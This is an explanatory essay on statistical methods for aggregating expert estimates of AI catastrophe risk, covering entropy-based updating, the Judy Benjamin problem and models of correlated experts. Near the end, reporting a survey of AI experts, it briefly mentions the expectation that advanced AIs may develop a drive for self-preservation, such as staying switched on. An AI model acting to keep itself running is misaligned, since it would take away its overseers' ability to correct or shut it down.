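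Equal weights have an even odder effect on the expected-deaths example. If all four outcomes start at 25%, the prior mean is 2.25 billion deaths, so matching 100 million now means tilting downwards. The probability of a billion deaths becomes 10%, and the probability of extinction falls to about 3 in a million:

| Prior probability of extinction | After matching a mean of 100 million deaths |
| --- | --- |
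| 0.01% | 1.05% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 0.0003% |

The analyst who began by thinking extinction very likely ends up thinking it almost impossible, and far less likely than the other two do. The update multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that is exponential in the outcome's size, so the largest outcome's probability is scaled down the most when the constraint lowers the mean, just as it is scaled up the most when the constraint raises it.

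Halpern and Koller prove that if a method of probabilistic inference avoids this dependence on how we describe the outcomes, and also ignores irrelevant information, it can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. With no information about a risk, such a method would only place the probability between 0 and 1. Even assuming by default that two unrelated events are independent is incompatible with fully avoiding the dependence on description.

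The difficulty is much smaller for an analyst who has a real prior. If catastrophe has a prior probability of 3%, splitting it into three causes divides the 3% among them instead of giving each cause a new share of the total. Grünwald shows that minimising relative entropy then gives the same answers in both descriptions, provided that both can express the constraint. This invariance, which Shore and Johnson's axioms require, lets the analyst carry a prior from one description to another but doesn't supply the prior.

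When no prior is available, Grünwald suggests giving equal weight to each distinct value of the constrained quantity. An analyst should then use the method only to draw conclusions about things that those values determine. This removes some arbitrary choices, but it gives the 25% prior for extinction. In this field, a rough prior based on past disasters or expert surveys is probably safer than a uniform one. But an analyst who takes the prior from a survey shouldn't also use that survey as the constraint.

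### Disagreement as a second moment

A constraint can also fix how widely the distribution spreads. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) gives an argument that seems to favour this. If someone measures a quantity ten times and uses only the average as a constraint, they discard what the results show about the variance, which breaks the rule of using all available information. Averaging a panel's answers discards their spread in the same way. A *second-moment constraint*, which constrains the expected square of the chance of catastrophe, could put that spread back.

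For two experts who say 1% and 20%, the mean is 10.5% and the standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points. The expected square of the chance must therefore be 0.105² + 0.095² = 0.02005. The tilting factor for a chance c is now exp(λ₁c + λ₂c²), and the first analyst's weights become:

| Chance of catastrophe | Prior | Matching the mean only | Matching the mean and the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
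| 0.1% | 25% | 29.6% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 25% | 29.3% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 25.9% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 15.2% | 4.8% |

Learning that the experts disagree has made the analyst far more certain, which it clearly should not do. Matching the mean alone left a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and adding the second constraint cut it to 9.5. Four fifths of the weight is now on a chance of 10%, which neither expert proposed.

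The calculation is correct, but the 9.5 points measure only the spread of the experts' reported numbers and leave out each expert's own uncertainty. On one hypothetical panel, the first expert is certain that the chance is 1%, and the second is certain that it is 20%. On another, both experts think that the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, so both report 10.5%. An analyst who averages the experts' second-order distributions gets the same result from either panel, with half the weight on 1% and half on 20%. But the spread of the reported numbers is 9.5 points on the first panel and zero on the second. Using that zero as a constraint would force the analyst to be certain that the chance is exactly 10.5%, even though both experts on the second panel think it is either 1% or 20%.

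The correct relationship is

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' means

and a panel that reports only single numbers supplies just the last term. If the expert at 1% has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the expert at 20% has one of 15 points, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 14.3 points, not 9.5. The term between experts can also mislead by being too large. Some of the spread may come from people defining catastrophe differently, which says nothing about how uncertain any of them is.

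Without a second-order distribution, the standard deviation constraint fails. A yes-or-no outcome scores 0 or 1, and squaring those scores doesn't change them, so the mean already fixes the variance. At 10.5%, the standard deviation of the outcome has to be 30.7 points, and requiring 9.5 would contradict the mean. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, which shares its title with Somazzi's paper, make a related objection to Jaynes's proposal to handle an uncertain constraint value by adding a constraint on its variance. They say that such a constraint acts "on the wrong space". Uncertainty about the average roll of a die is different from variation among individual rolls, just as uncertainty about the risk of catastrophe is different from variation in whether one occurs.

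## What goes wrong when estimates are conditional on a scenario?

An expert who gives a probability of catastrophe assuming rapid AI progress hasn't said how likely rapid progress is. Minimum relative entropy updating can use such an estimate as a constraint, but it then lowers the analyst's probability of rapid progress, whether the expert's estimate is higher or lower than the analyst's. Philosophers have argued about this behaviour since 1981, mostly through an example about a lost soldier.

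### Judy Benjamin

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) takes its example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during war games. Half of the area belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then radios an officer, who doesn't know whether the patrol has strayed into Red territory but says that if it has, the probability is 3/4 that it is in the Headquarters area. The radio gives out before she learns anything else.

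Most people think Judy should still give Blue territory a probability of 1/2. Van Fraassen found that seminar and conference audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer, according to Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*. Minimising relative entropy gives a different one:

| Area | Before the message | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red, Second Company | 25% | 12% |
| Red, Headquarters | 25% | 35% |
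| Blue | 50% | 53% |

If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would rise to 58%, and it approaches 2/3 as the officer's number approaches 1. The rise does not depend on which area is more dangerous, because Blue would have risen to the same 53% if the officer had given the 3/4 to the Second Company area. Van Fraassen's comment that Judy seems to be indulging in wishful thinking, since enemy headquarters is a dangerous place, therefore does not explain the rise.

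### Why the scenario loses probability

Let a be the scenario's prior probability and a′ its new one. Let D be the relative entropy of the new conditional distribution to the old one, counting only outcomes inside the scenario. Nothing outside the scenario needs to change except its total weight, so the relative entropy of the whole update is

a′ log(a′ / a) + (1 − a′) log((1 − a′) / (1 − a)) + a′D

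The first two terms are the cost of changing the scenario's probability, and the last is the cost of the new conditional estimate. Gaifman and Vasudevan use this division to explain the effect. The last term contains a′ because relative entropy weights each outcome by its new probability, so the new estimate costs less if the scenario is less likely. Lowering a′ slightly below a costs almost nothing in the first two terms and saves a proportionate amount in the third, so it always pays to lower it a little. Setting the derivative to zero gives

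a′ / (1 − a′) = exp(−D) × a / (1 − a)

The update multiplies the scenario's weight by exp(−D) and rescales the weights to sum to one. For Judy, D is 0.75 log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.131, and exp(−0.131) is 0.877. The weight on Red falls from 0.5 to 0.439, and rescaling raises it to 0.467.

Since D is positive whenever the conditional distribution changes, the scenario loses probability whether the estimate rises or falls. This is why updates on conditional probabilities are always deceptive in Gaifman and Vasudevan's sense. Teddy Seidenfeld proved the general result in 1987, and Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof extends it to other measures, including D†.

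### Rapid and slow AI progress

Suppose an analyst gives rapid and slow AI progress 50% each, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% in both. An expert then says that the chance is 50% if progress is rapid. The relative entropy is

D = 0.5 log(0.50 / 0.02) + 0.5 log(0.50 / 0.98) = 1.273

and exp(−1.273) is 0.28. The weight on rapid progress falls from 0.50 to 0.14, which is 21.9% after rescaling. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.219 × 0.50 + 0.781 × 0.02 = 12.5%. If the analyst had kept rapid progress at 50%, it would have been 26%.

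The table shows the same calculation for other answers. The 10% is the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP median for 2100, conditional on rapid progress. The prior already matches the 2% for slow progress.

| Expert's chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid | Rapid progress after the update | Catastrophe after the update | Catastrophe if rapid progress stays at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
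| 0.1% | 49.6% | 1.06% | 1.05% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 47.9% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 12.5% | 26% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 46% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 51% |

With LEAP's 10%, the distortion is only 0.2 percentage points and easy to miss, but higher estimates give absurd results. The analyst's probability of catastrophe peaks at about 13%, when the expert says about 41%, and then falls so far that an estimate of 90% gives a lower probability than an estimate of 10%.

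If a survey supplies an estimate for each scenario, each scenario's weight is multiplied by its own factor of exp(−D), and the scenario whose estimate moved further usually loses weight. If D is the same for both scenarios, the weights don't change. An analyst who starts with an estimate of 5% in both scenarios and adopts LEAP's estimates, 10% under rapid progress and 2% under the other scenario, lowers the probability of rapid progress only from 50% to 49.8%.

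These updates are also shifty in Gaifman and Vasudevan's sense, because whether the analyst's probability of rapid progress rises or falls depends on which question the analyst asks. An analyst who asks experts about only one scenario, rapid or slow progress, will come to think that scenario less likely. If the expert's 50% had been conditional on slow progress, the analyst's probability of rapid progress would have risen to 78.1%.

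### Fixing the scenario's probability

An analyst can prevent this by adding a second constraint that holds the probability of rapid progress at 50%. The constraint is easy to justify if the expert was asked only about catastrophe and the analyst has separate reasons for the 50%. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, suggest that Judy could likewise hold her 1/2 fixed. The officer admits not knowing where Judy is, and she might take this as an instruction to stay undecided between Red and Blue.

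They also prove that the second constraint removes most of the dispute about how to measure closeness. Without it, the measures disagree badly about the expert who says 50%:

| Measure minimised | Rapid progress | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D† | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Relative entropy | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Hellinger distance | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Relative entropy of the prior to the new distribution | 50% | 26% |

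(Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities.) All four measures reproduce Jeffrey's rule, so we can't use that test to choose between them. With rapid progress fixed at 50%, all four give 26%.

The method in the last row reverses the usual direction and measures relative entropy from the new distribution to the prior. The amount that the new conditional estimate adds to this measure is proportional to the scenario's old probability. The analyst can't change that probability, so making the scenario less likely doesn't reduce the amount added. Eva and colleagues recommend this direction in general. They argue that someone who measures accuracy by the logarithmic score should choose, among the distributions that meet the constraint, the one with the highest expected accuracy under their prior. Minimizing the reversed measure selects that distribution.

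Reversing the direction also gives up exponential tilting everywhere, so independent risks are no longer guaranteed to stay independent. For the analyst who gives four chances equal weight and matches a mean of 5%, the weight on the 50% value would end at 5.6% instead of 4.4%. It seems simpler to keep the original direction of relative entropy and add the scenario's probability as a constraint.

The result is also easy to calculate by hand with Adams conditionalization, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley that McNamara (2024) sets out. The rule rescales only the outcomes inside the scenario. In the example, the prior gives 1% to rapid progress with catastrophe and 49% to rapid progress without it. The rule multiplies the first by 0.50 / 0.02 and the second by 0.50 / 0.98, so each becomes 25%, and the probability of slow progress stays the same. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new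 resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, get the same answer by applying Jeffrey's rule to these three groups of outcomes.

But someone still has to supply the scenario's probability. LEAP's own figures appear to imply a probability of 37.5% for rapid progress. If rapid and slow progress were the only possibilities, that is the probability at which estimates of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress would average to the panel's overall 5%. This is a rough guide at best, because progress could fall between the two scenarios, and a panel's three medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities would. It would be better to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is.

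### Modelling why the report arrived

Grove and Halpern instead treat the officer's message as a fact about what headquarters believes, so that Judy can condition on it in the ordinary way. To do this, she needs a prior distribution over headquarters' possible beliefs. They assume that she considers every way of dividing probability among the four areas equally likely, that headquarters would always have reported its number for the Red areas and nothing else, and that she trusts headquarters. Her own probability for any area is then her expectation of the probability headquarters assigns to it.

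Under these assumptions, headquarters' opinion about Blue is independent of its opinion about the split within Red. Judy therefore learns nothing about Blue from hearing the split, and her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever number the officer gives. Grünwald and Halpern cite Seidenfeld's result that no enlarged model exists in which conditioning gives the same answer as minimum relative entropy in this case.

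For AI, the independence assumption is doubtful. People who think rapid progress would be very dangerous may also be more likely to expect it, if both views come from expecting AI to be very capable. Suppose the analyst believes that experts who put the probability of catastrophe given rapid progress at 50% typically give rapid progress a probability of 70%, and trusts them on both questions. On hearing "50%", the analyst should then raise the probability of rapid progress to 70% and that of catastrophe to 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 35.6%. Neither minimum relative entropy nor a fixed scenario probability can produce this result, because both ignore what the analyst can infer from the answer about the expert's other opinions.

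How the estimate was obtained also matters. On a survey, everyone answers the same question, so the fact that an expert gave a number for rapid progress carries no information. But an expert who volunteers the same number in an interview may have chosen that scenario because they expect it. Grove and Halpern similarly warn that if headquarters could have sent other kinds of message, its decision to send this one is itself evidence.

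### One constraint at a time

An analyst who imposes estimates one at a time can easily undo earlier ones. Suppose the analyst first fixes the probability of rapid progress at 50%, which is already its value, and then imposes the expert's 50% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress. The probability of rapid progress falls to 21.9%, the same result as without the first constraint. In the opposite order, the second step restores the probability of rapid progress to 50% and leaves the conditional estimate unchanged, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 26%.

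Sometimes neither order works. Suppose one expert says that the overall probability of catastrophe is 5%, and another says that it is 50% if progress is rapid. Starting from the same prior:

| Order | Rapid progress | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall 5% first | 30.4% | 18.7% | 50% |
| Conditional 50% first | 16.3% | 5% | 26.9% |
| Both together | 9.5% | 5% | 50% |

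In each sequence, only the last estimate still holds. Alternating the two steps eventually leads to the bottom row, but imposing both constraints at once is easier.

The bottom row is also questionable. The two estimates together imply that the probability of rapid progress is at most 10%, because half of it counts toward the overall 5% chance of catastrophe. The method puts rapid progress just below that limit, and to do so it cuts the chance of catastrophe under slow progress from 2% to about 0.3%, even though neither expert gave an opinion on that chance.

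### Is the entropy answer right after all?

P. M. Williams offered a defence in correspondence with van Fraassen, who added it to his paper in a footnote. Suppose the officer is certain that if the patrol is in Red territory, it is in the Headquarters area. Judy can then rule out the Red Second Company area, and ordinary conditioning leaves three equally likely areas. Two of them are Blue, so the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. If a report of 100% raises it to 2/3, a report of 99.9% should presumably raise it to nearly that. If it stayed at 1/2 for every number short of certainty, it would have to jump to 2/3 at 100%.

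Grove and Halpern reply that the jump appears only if we read the message as a constraint on Judy's beliefs. On their reading, a report of 100% means that headquarters' probability is extremely close to one, so Judy doesn't learn that any area is impossible. That seems right for surveys, where one expert's answer of "100%" doesn't require the rest of us to treat the alternatives as impossible.

Eva and colleagues accept the conditioning argument when the conditional is certain. Learning that a scenario guarantees some result rules out every case where the scenario happens without that result, so the scenario should become less likely. McNamara objects that this can't be right for every conditional. In his example, Harry sees Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that her father will take her skiing if she passed her exam. Harry should now think it more likely that she passed. Eva and colleagues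 answer that the outfit is also evidence, and that conditioning on both it and the conditional gives the intuitive result.

Another of their examples fits AI better. Sarah plans to have drinks at sunset, indoors if it rains. Marian then tells her that they can't have them if it rains. This shouldn't make Sarah think rain is less likely. Marian must have a reason, such as a wedding party that has booked the indoor area, and the booking has nothing to do with the weather. If Sarah adds that reason to her model and conditions on it, her probability of rain stays the same. An expert who thinks rapid progress would certainly end in catastrophe presumably has a reason too, perhaps that safety research couldn't keep up. If the analyst adds this reason to the model, treats it as independent of how fast AI will advance, and conditions on it, the probability of rapid progress stays at 50% instead of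 falling to 2%.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, also defends the entropy answer, interpreting it as a form of charity in which Judy assumes that the officer's report leaves out no relevant information. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, disputes this interpretation and gives a new example that favours Douven and Romeijn. Such charity is hard to extend to a survey in any case, because experts leave out whatever the questions don't cover. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that intuition about Judy's case, properly examined, supports the entropy answer, even though assumptions about independence seem to count against it.

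Sometimes a conditional estimate should change the scenario's probability. Eva and colleagues describe a scientist, Lena, who strongly expects a certain experimental result although all her theories make it unlikely. When an assistant finds a mistake and tells her that one theory predicts the result after all, she rightly becomes more confident in that theory. If she had strongly expected the result not to occur, the same correction should have made her less confident in it. Applying this reasoning to AI requires independent evidence about the overall risk. An analyst who has good grounds for a 2% overall probability of catastrophe, and then accepts a 50% probability given rapid progress, must conclude that rapid progress is at most 4% likely. The analyst in the main example has no such grounds if the overall 2% was only the average of two guesses, one of which the expert has now replaced.

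## What happens when the experts share evidence?

If a hundred experts all say 5%, an analyst who turns each answer into a moment constraint gets the same result as with one expert, because the other 99 constraints repeat the first. This is reasonable if all hundred got their number from the same report. If they each found separate evidence, their agreement should affect the result, but the method ignores it.

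Suppose the analyst and two experts all start with a 1% probability of AI catastrophe. Each expert then studies some evidence and arrives at 10%. If they studied the same evidence, the analyst should say 10% too, since the second expert adds nothing. If they studied independent evidence, the analyst should go higher than either of them. Each expert's evidence raised the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, and independent factors multiply:

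(1/99) × 11 × 11 = 1.22, and 1.22 / (1 + 1.22) ≈ 55%

"Independent" here means *conditionally independent*. If we already knew whether the catastrophe happens, learning one expert's report would not help us predict the other's. Neither expert would say 55%, because each has seen only half of the evidence.

Constraints on the event alone give 10%, the right answer for two experts who share everything.

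### Including the reports in the distribution

Another version of the method uses a joint distribution over the experts' reports and whether the event happens. Levy and Delic proposed it in 1994, and *Maximum Entropy Aggregation of Expert Predictions* (Myung, Ramamoorti and Bailey, 1996) built on their work. *Aggregation of not necessarily independent opinions* (Basili and Pratelli, 2013) describes the constraints. Each expert has a competence score from 0 to 1, based on how far their predictions were from what happened, and the covariance between each pair of experts supplies further constraints. The solution has a simple formula only if the experts are fully dependent or fully independent. Otherwise a computer has to search for the solution.

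We can put the two experts into a small model of this kind, with many similar cases. Each expert says 10% in one case out of twenty and about 0.5% in the rest. The event happens in 1% of all cases, and in 10% of the cases where a given expert says 10%. These constraints relate each expert to the event but not to the other expert. The table shows the effect of adding a constraint on how often both experts say 10% about the same case.

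| How often both experts say 10% | Probability of the event when they do |
| --- | --- |
| No constraint (works out at 0.45%) | 55% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% (always together) | 10% |

Without a constraint on how often the experts agree, the maximum entropy solution makes their reports conditionally independent given the outcome. This is because exponential tilting gives the solution one factor for each constraint, and none of these factors involves both experts. *A maximum entropy approach to multiple classifiers combination* (Fouss and Saerens, 2004) gives a general formula with the same structure for any number of experts, in which only constraints on agreement produce factors that link two experts.

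Myung and colleagues describe their aggregated prediction as "maximally non committal" about information the analyst doesn't have. The phrase describes the joint distribution fairly but is misleading about the probability people care about, because leaving out the dependence between experts produces the most extreme number in the table. To get above 55%, the analyst would have to assume that the experts agree less often than conditional independence implies. An analyst who doesn't know how two experts are related should probably try several values for their agreement instead of using only the one implied by maximum entropy.

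Fouss and Saerens also object to how Myung and colleagues use the reports. They argue that an expert who states a probability hasn't made a definite decision to condition on. The small model above avoids this problem by treating the statement "10%" as the event, but then the analyst has to know how often the expert would have said it.

In their own model, an expert's probability is how often that expert would choose an outcome, and each expert also has a success rate. In one simulation, two experts give an outcome 30% and a third gives it 80%. If all three have a success rate of 70%, a weighted average gives 47% and maximum entropy gives about 52%. The two experts who agree don't outvote the third, because the constraints limit the probability to between 50% and 60%. If an expert chooses the outcome 30% of the time and is wrong 30% of the time, the outcome's probability is at most 60%, and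 a second expert with the same numbers doesn't lower that limit. The third expert's numbers imply a probability of at least 50%. If that expert's success rate is above 80%, no solution exists. The simulations include no constraints on agreement between experts, so the 52% also assumes conditional independence.

Success rates are a bad way to describe experts on rare events. Suppose a sceptic would predict AI catastrophe 1% of the time and has a success rate of 90%. Of the 10% of cases the sceptic gets wrong, at most one percentage point can be false alarms, so at least nine must be catastrophes the sceptic failed to predict. The 90% success rate therefore forces the probability of catastrophe up to at least 9%. Fouss and Saerens mention that specifying how often an expert makes each kind of error would fix this, but nobody has the records to do that for AI catastrophe.

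### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

A simpler approach describes the dependence with a single correlation. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, assumes that, for a given outcome, the experts' log odds follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose the n experts are equally good, each is calibrated (so that we would adopt any one expert's number if we heard nobody else), and every pair has the same correlation r. Then

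combined log odds = prior log odds + n / (1 + (n − 1)r) × average shift

where an expert's shift is the distance from the prior log odds to the expert's log odds. The multiplier is the *effective number of experts*. It equals n if r is zero and 1 if r is one. For two experts with a correlation of 0.5, it is 2/1.5, or 1.33. Raising the factor of 11 to the power 1.33 gives 24.5, and 24.5/99 corresponds to a probability of about 20%.

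The same formula comes from older work on estimating quantities. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors have a joint normal distribution. They found that the limits on what a dependent group can contribute tend to be remarkably low. Here the limit is 1/r, however many experts join the panel. The next table assumes a prior of 1% and 30 experts who all say 10%.

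| Correlation | Effective number of experts | Limit for a larger panel | Combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | none | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Thirty experts with a correlation of 0.5 provide slightly less information than two independent ones. Correlations this high are not unusual. Basili and Pratelli cite two studies from the 1980s in which correlations among experts' forecasts could exceed 0.80. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls high dependence typical and regards it as the main difficulty in combining opinions.

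The combined probability is also very sensitive to the correlation. An analyst who is sure only that the correlation is at least 0.5 can defend any answer from 10% to 51%. At a correlation of 0.2, the formula would make catastrophe nearly certain even though no expert on the panel gave it more than a 10% chance. That is a good reason to distrust the formula at low correlations, where it multiplies even a small error in the model many times.

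Kahn used ten simulated experts to test how ignoring dependence affects combined forecasts. When the experts' forecasts were conditionally independent, the rule that assumed independence did as well as the full model. With correlations of 0.2 and 0.5, that rule's scores fell sharply, and they fell further as more experts were added. At 0.5, a plain average of the probabilities did about as well as the full model.

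Real panels seldom have the same correlation between every pair of experts. Suppose 25 of the 30 experts belong to one school of thought and 5 to another, with a correlation of 0.8 within each school and 0.2 between them. The panel is then equivalent to 1.95 independent experts. The larger school contributes 1.00 of this and the smaller one 0.95, so each member of the smaller school has nearly five times as much influence. A plain average would give the larger school 83% of the weight, while this model gives it 51%. Inviting more people from the larger school would hardly change the result.

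All of these calculations depend on the prior, which in Kahn's model stands for the background information that the analyst and the experts have in common. (An analyst with private information counts as one more expert.) Here are the two experts who say 10% again, with different shared priors:

| Shared prior | Same evidence | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 55% |
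| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

If the experts began at 20% and now say 10%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, and combining their evidence lowers the probability below 10%. So the analyst can't tell whether the answer should be above or below 10% without knowing where the experts started. Kahn notes that accounts of the independent rule often leave out the prior term. Leaving it out amounts to assuming a prior of 50%, which would turn two answers of 10% into 1.2%.

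The shared prior for AI catastrophe is hard to determine, because most experts probably couldn't say what probability they would have given before reading anything about it.

### What the experts have in common

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) models the experts' evidence itself. A correlation summarises how their answers move together but doesn't describe what they both know. The paper begins with an example in which someone draws a coin from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this flip should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips of the coin, and both landed heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so their probabilities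 alone aren't enough to choose between the two combined answers.

Their general model treats the evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of the pieces in one part of the pool, and two forecasters are more dependent the more their parts overlap. They use the model to work out how far to push an average forecast away from 50%, which is called extremising.

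In the original model the event has a prior probability of 50%, but raising the total it needs brings the prior down to 1%. If each of the two experts then says 10%, the combined probabilities are:

| Overlap between the experts | Each sees a fifth of the evidence | Each sees two fifths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 78% |
| Half of what each sees | 19% | 21% |
| All of it | 10% | 10% |

When the experts share half of the evidence, this model and Kahn's give nearly the same probability, about 20%. The two models can differ a lot when the experts share none. If two experts have together seen four fifths of all the relevant evidence, little remains that could change their conclusions, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

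Another of the paper's examples shows that knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps isn't always enough to combine their probabilities correctly. In it, four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely. One expert knows only whether the truth is in the pair A and B, and the other knows only whether it is in the pair A and C, so what one knows is independent of what the other knows. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in A and D and zero in B and C, each expert says 10% whatever they learn, but together they could work out the situation and would say either 20% or zero. If the chance is 10% in all four situations, each expert also says 10%, and sharing evidence wouldn't change that. Because the experts give the same numbers in both cases, no way of combining those numbers can tell the cases apart.

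Asking the experts for their reasons can show which evidence they share. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each person's belief as a total of separate pieces of information, some of which other people also hold. A written explanation lets later readers identify the pieces and count each one once, which they can't do from a probability alone because it reveals only the total. The paper also proposes a payment scheme, since explanations take effort and people have no reason to write them if a number earns as much.

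Suppose each of the two experts has two pieces of evidence, one of which they share. If all three pieces are equally strong, each one multiplies the odds by √11, or 3.3. Counting each piece once raises the odds by a factor of 36.5 and the probability from 1% to 27%. Kahn's formula with a correlation of 0.5 gives a lower probability, 20%, because two matching high answers suggest that the shared piece was the strongest. If the experts' explanations show that only the shared piece raised the odds, the answer falls to 10%.

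LEAP already collects explanations, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* analyses 1.7 million words of them. An analyst could sort the arguments about catastrophe and count the distinct ones. But it isn't obvious how to split an argument into pieces, or how much each piece should change the odds.

### Learning the dependence from past cases

With enough past cases, each recording every expert's report and the actual outcome, an analyst could skip the modelling and observe how often the event happened after each combination of reports. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, calculate how many cases are needed to find a rule whose forecasts have a mean squared difference of at most ε from those of the best possible rule.

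If each of n experts can receive any of m different signals, the number of cases needed in the worst case is at least about

m^(n−2) / ε

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 30 experts with only two possible signals each, the numerator is 2²⁸, or about 270 million. The number is so large because the experts' signals can depend on each other in arbitrarily complicated ways, and the analyst has to learn the probability of each combination.

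If the experts are conditionally independent, about 1/ε² cases are enough, however many experts there are. The best rule then multiplies the experts' odds and corrects for the shared prior, as in the 55% example, so only the prior has to be learned. Rare events still require many cases because the error must be small. When the probability is near 5%, a typical error of 10 percentage points would make the rule useless. Reducing that error to 2 points means setting ε to 0.02², or 0.0004. By Lin and Chen's bounds, the number of cases needed is then between 2,500 and 6 million. Several well-known studies of forecast aggregation had between 24 and 100 cases.

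These are worst-case results, and the problem is far easier if we assume that every pair of experts has the same correlation. But we would still need good enough data to estimate that correlation, and there are no past cases of AI catastrophe.

### How much do AI experts share?

Some indirect evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. On a five-point scale of agreement with "catastrophic risks are overstated", AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 and people in industry averaged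 3.6.

The two groups had also learned different things. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such concepts. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

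This looks much like the panel with two schools of thought, but Field measured whether one belief goes with another in the same person, not whether two people make the same mistake. The survey's response rate was also only 10%, so the beliefs may be more strongly or more weakly linked among AI experts in general.

The adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters gives more evidence about where the bundles come from. Participants read background material and argued with each other for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, but many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.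 The answer to one of the best short-term questions they found, which should be settled by 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

If the two sides had disagreed because they held different evidence, eight weeks of sharing it should have brought them much closer. More likely, they disagreed because they started from different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, after a more intelligent one arrived. So a panel that includes both camps probably has no shared prior, and none of the formulas above apply to it as they stand. An analyst could apply them within each camp, but would then have to decide how much to trust each prior.

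Forecasts within a camp are probably strongly dependent. The concerned participants were recruited through referrals from one funder's staff and from the wider effective altruism community. For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that participants treat each other's opinions as evidence.

Some procedures deliberately make experts' answers depend on one another, such as the team debates in the 2022 tournament and the shared ratings in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which ran for three rounds according to MIT Sloan. Sharing views may well make individual answers more accurate, but it also makes the final agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been before the experts shared their views.

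LEAP's experts answer separately, but they follow the same news. In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. When it asked how soon a major government would restrict the release of an AI system, forecasters who expected early action cited the same event, a company's decision to withhold a model.

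### Why nobody can measure the correlation directly

None of this gives a value for r, and neither does the spread of the experts' answers. Suppose each answer, in log odds, is off by a shared error plus an individual error. The correlation between two experts' errors is then the shared variance divided by the total variance. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, shared errors with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 give correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The answers are equally spread out in all three cases, because a shared error moves them all together.

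On many questions, LEAP also asks the experts how uncertain they are. Across those questions, 49% of the total variation in forecasts lies within experts and 51% between them. If the experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, the average expert's squared error should equal the variation within experts, or 49% of the total. That error has two parts: the expert's squared distance from the panel's average, which averages 51%, and the squared error the panel shares. The shared part would then have to be −2%, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative.

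A squared error can't be negative. The 49% is an average over many questions, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but even zero would require the panel's average to be perfectly accurate. The experts are much more likely to be overconfident. On one question, the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist, 53% of the variation lies within experts and 47% between them. If the experts are right about their own uncertainty, the shared part is 6 and the correlation is 6/53, or 0.11. If their squared errors turn out to be twice as large as they expect, the shared part is 59 and the correlation is 59/106, or 0.56. In a large panel, the effective number of experts would then be about two instead of nine.

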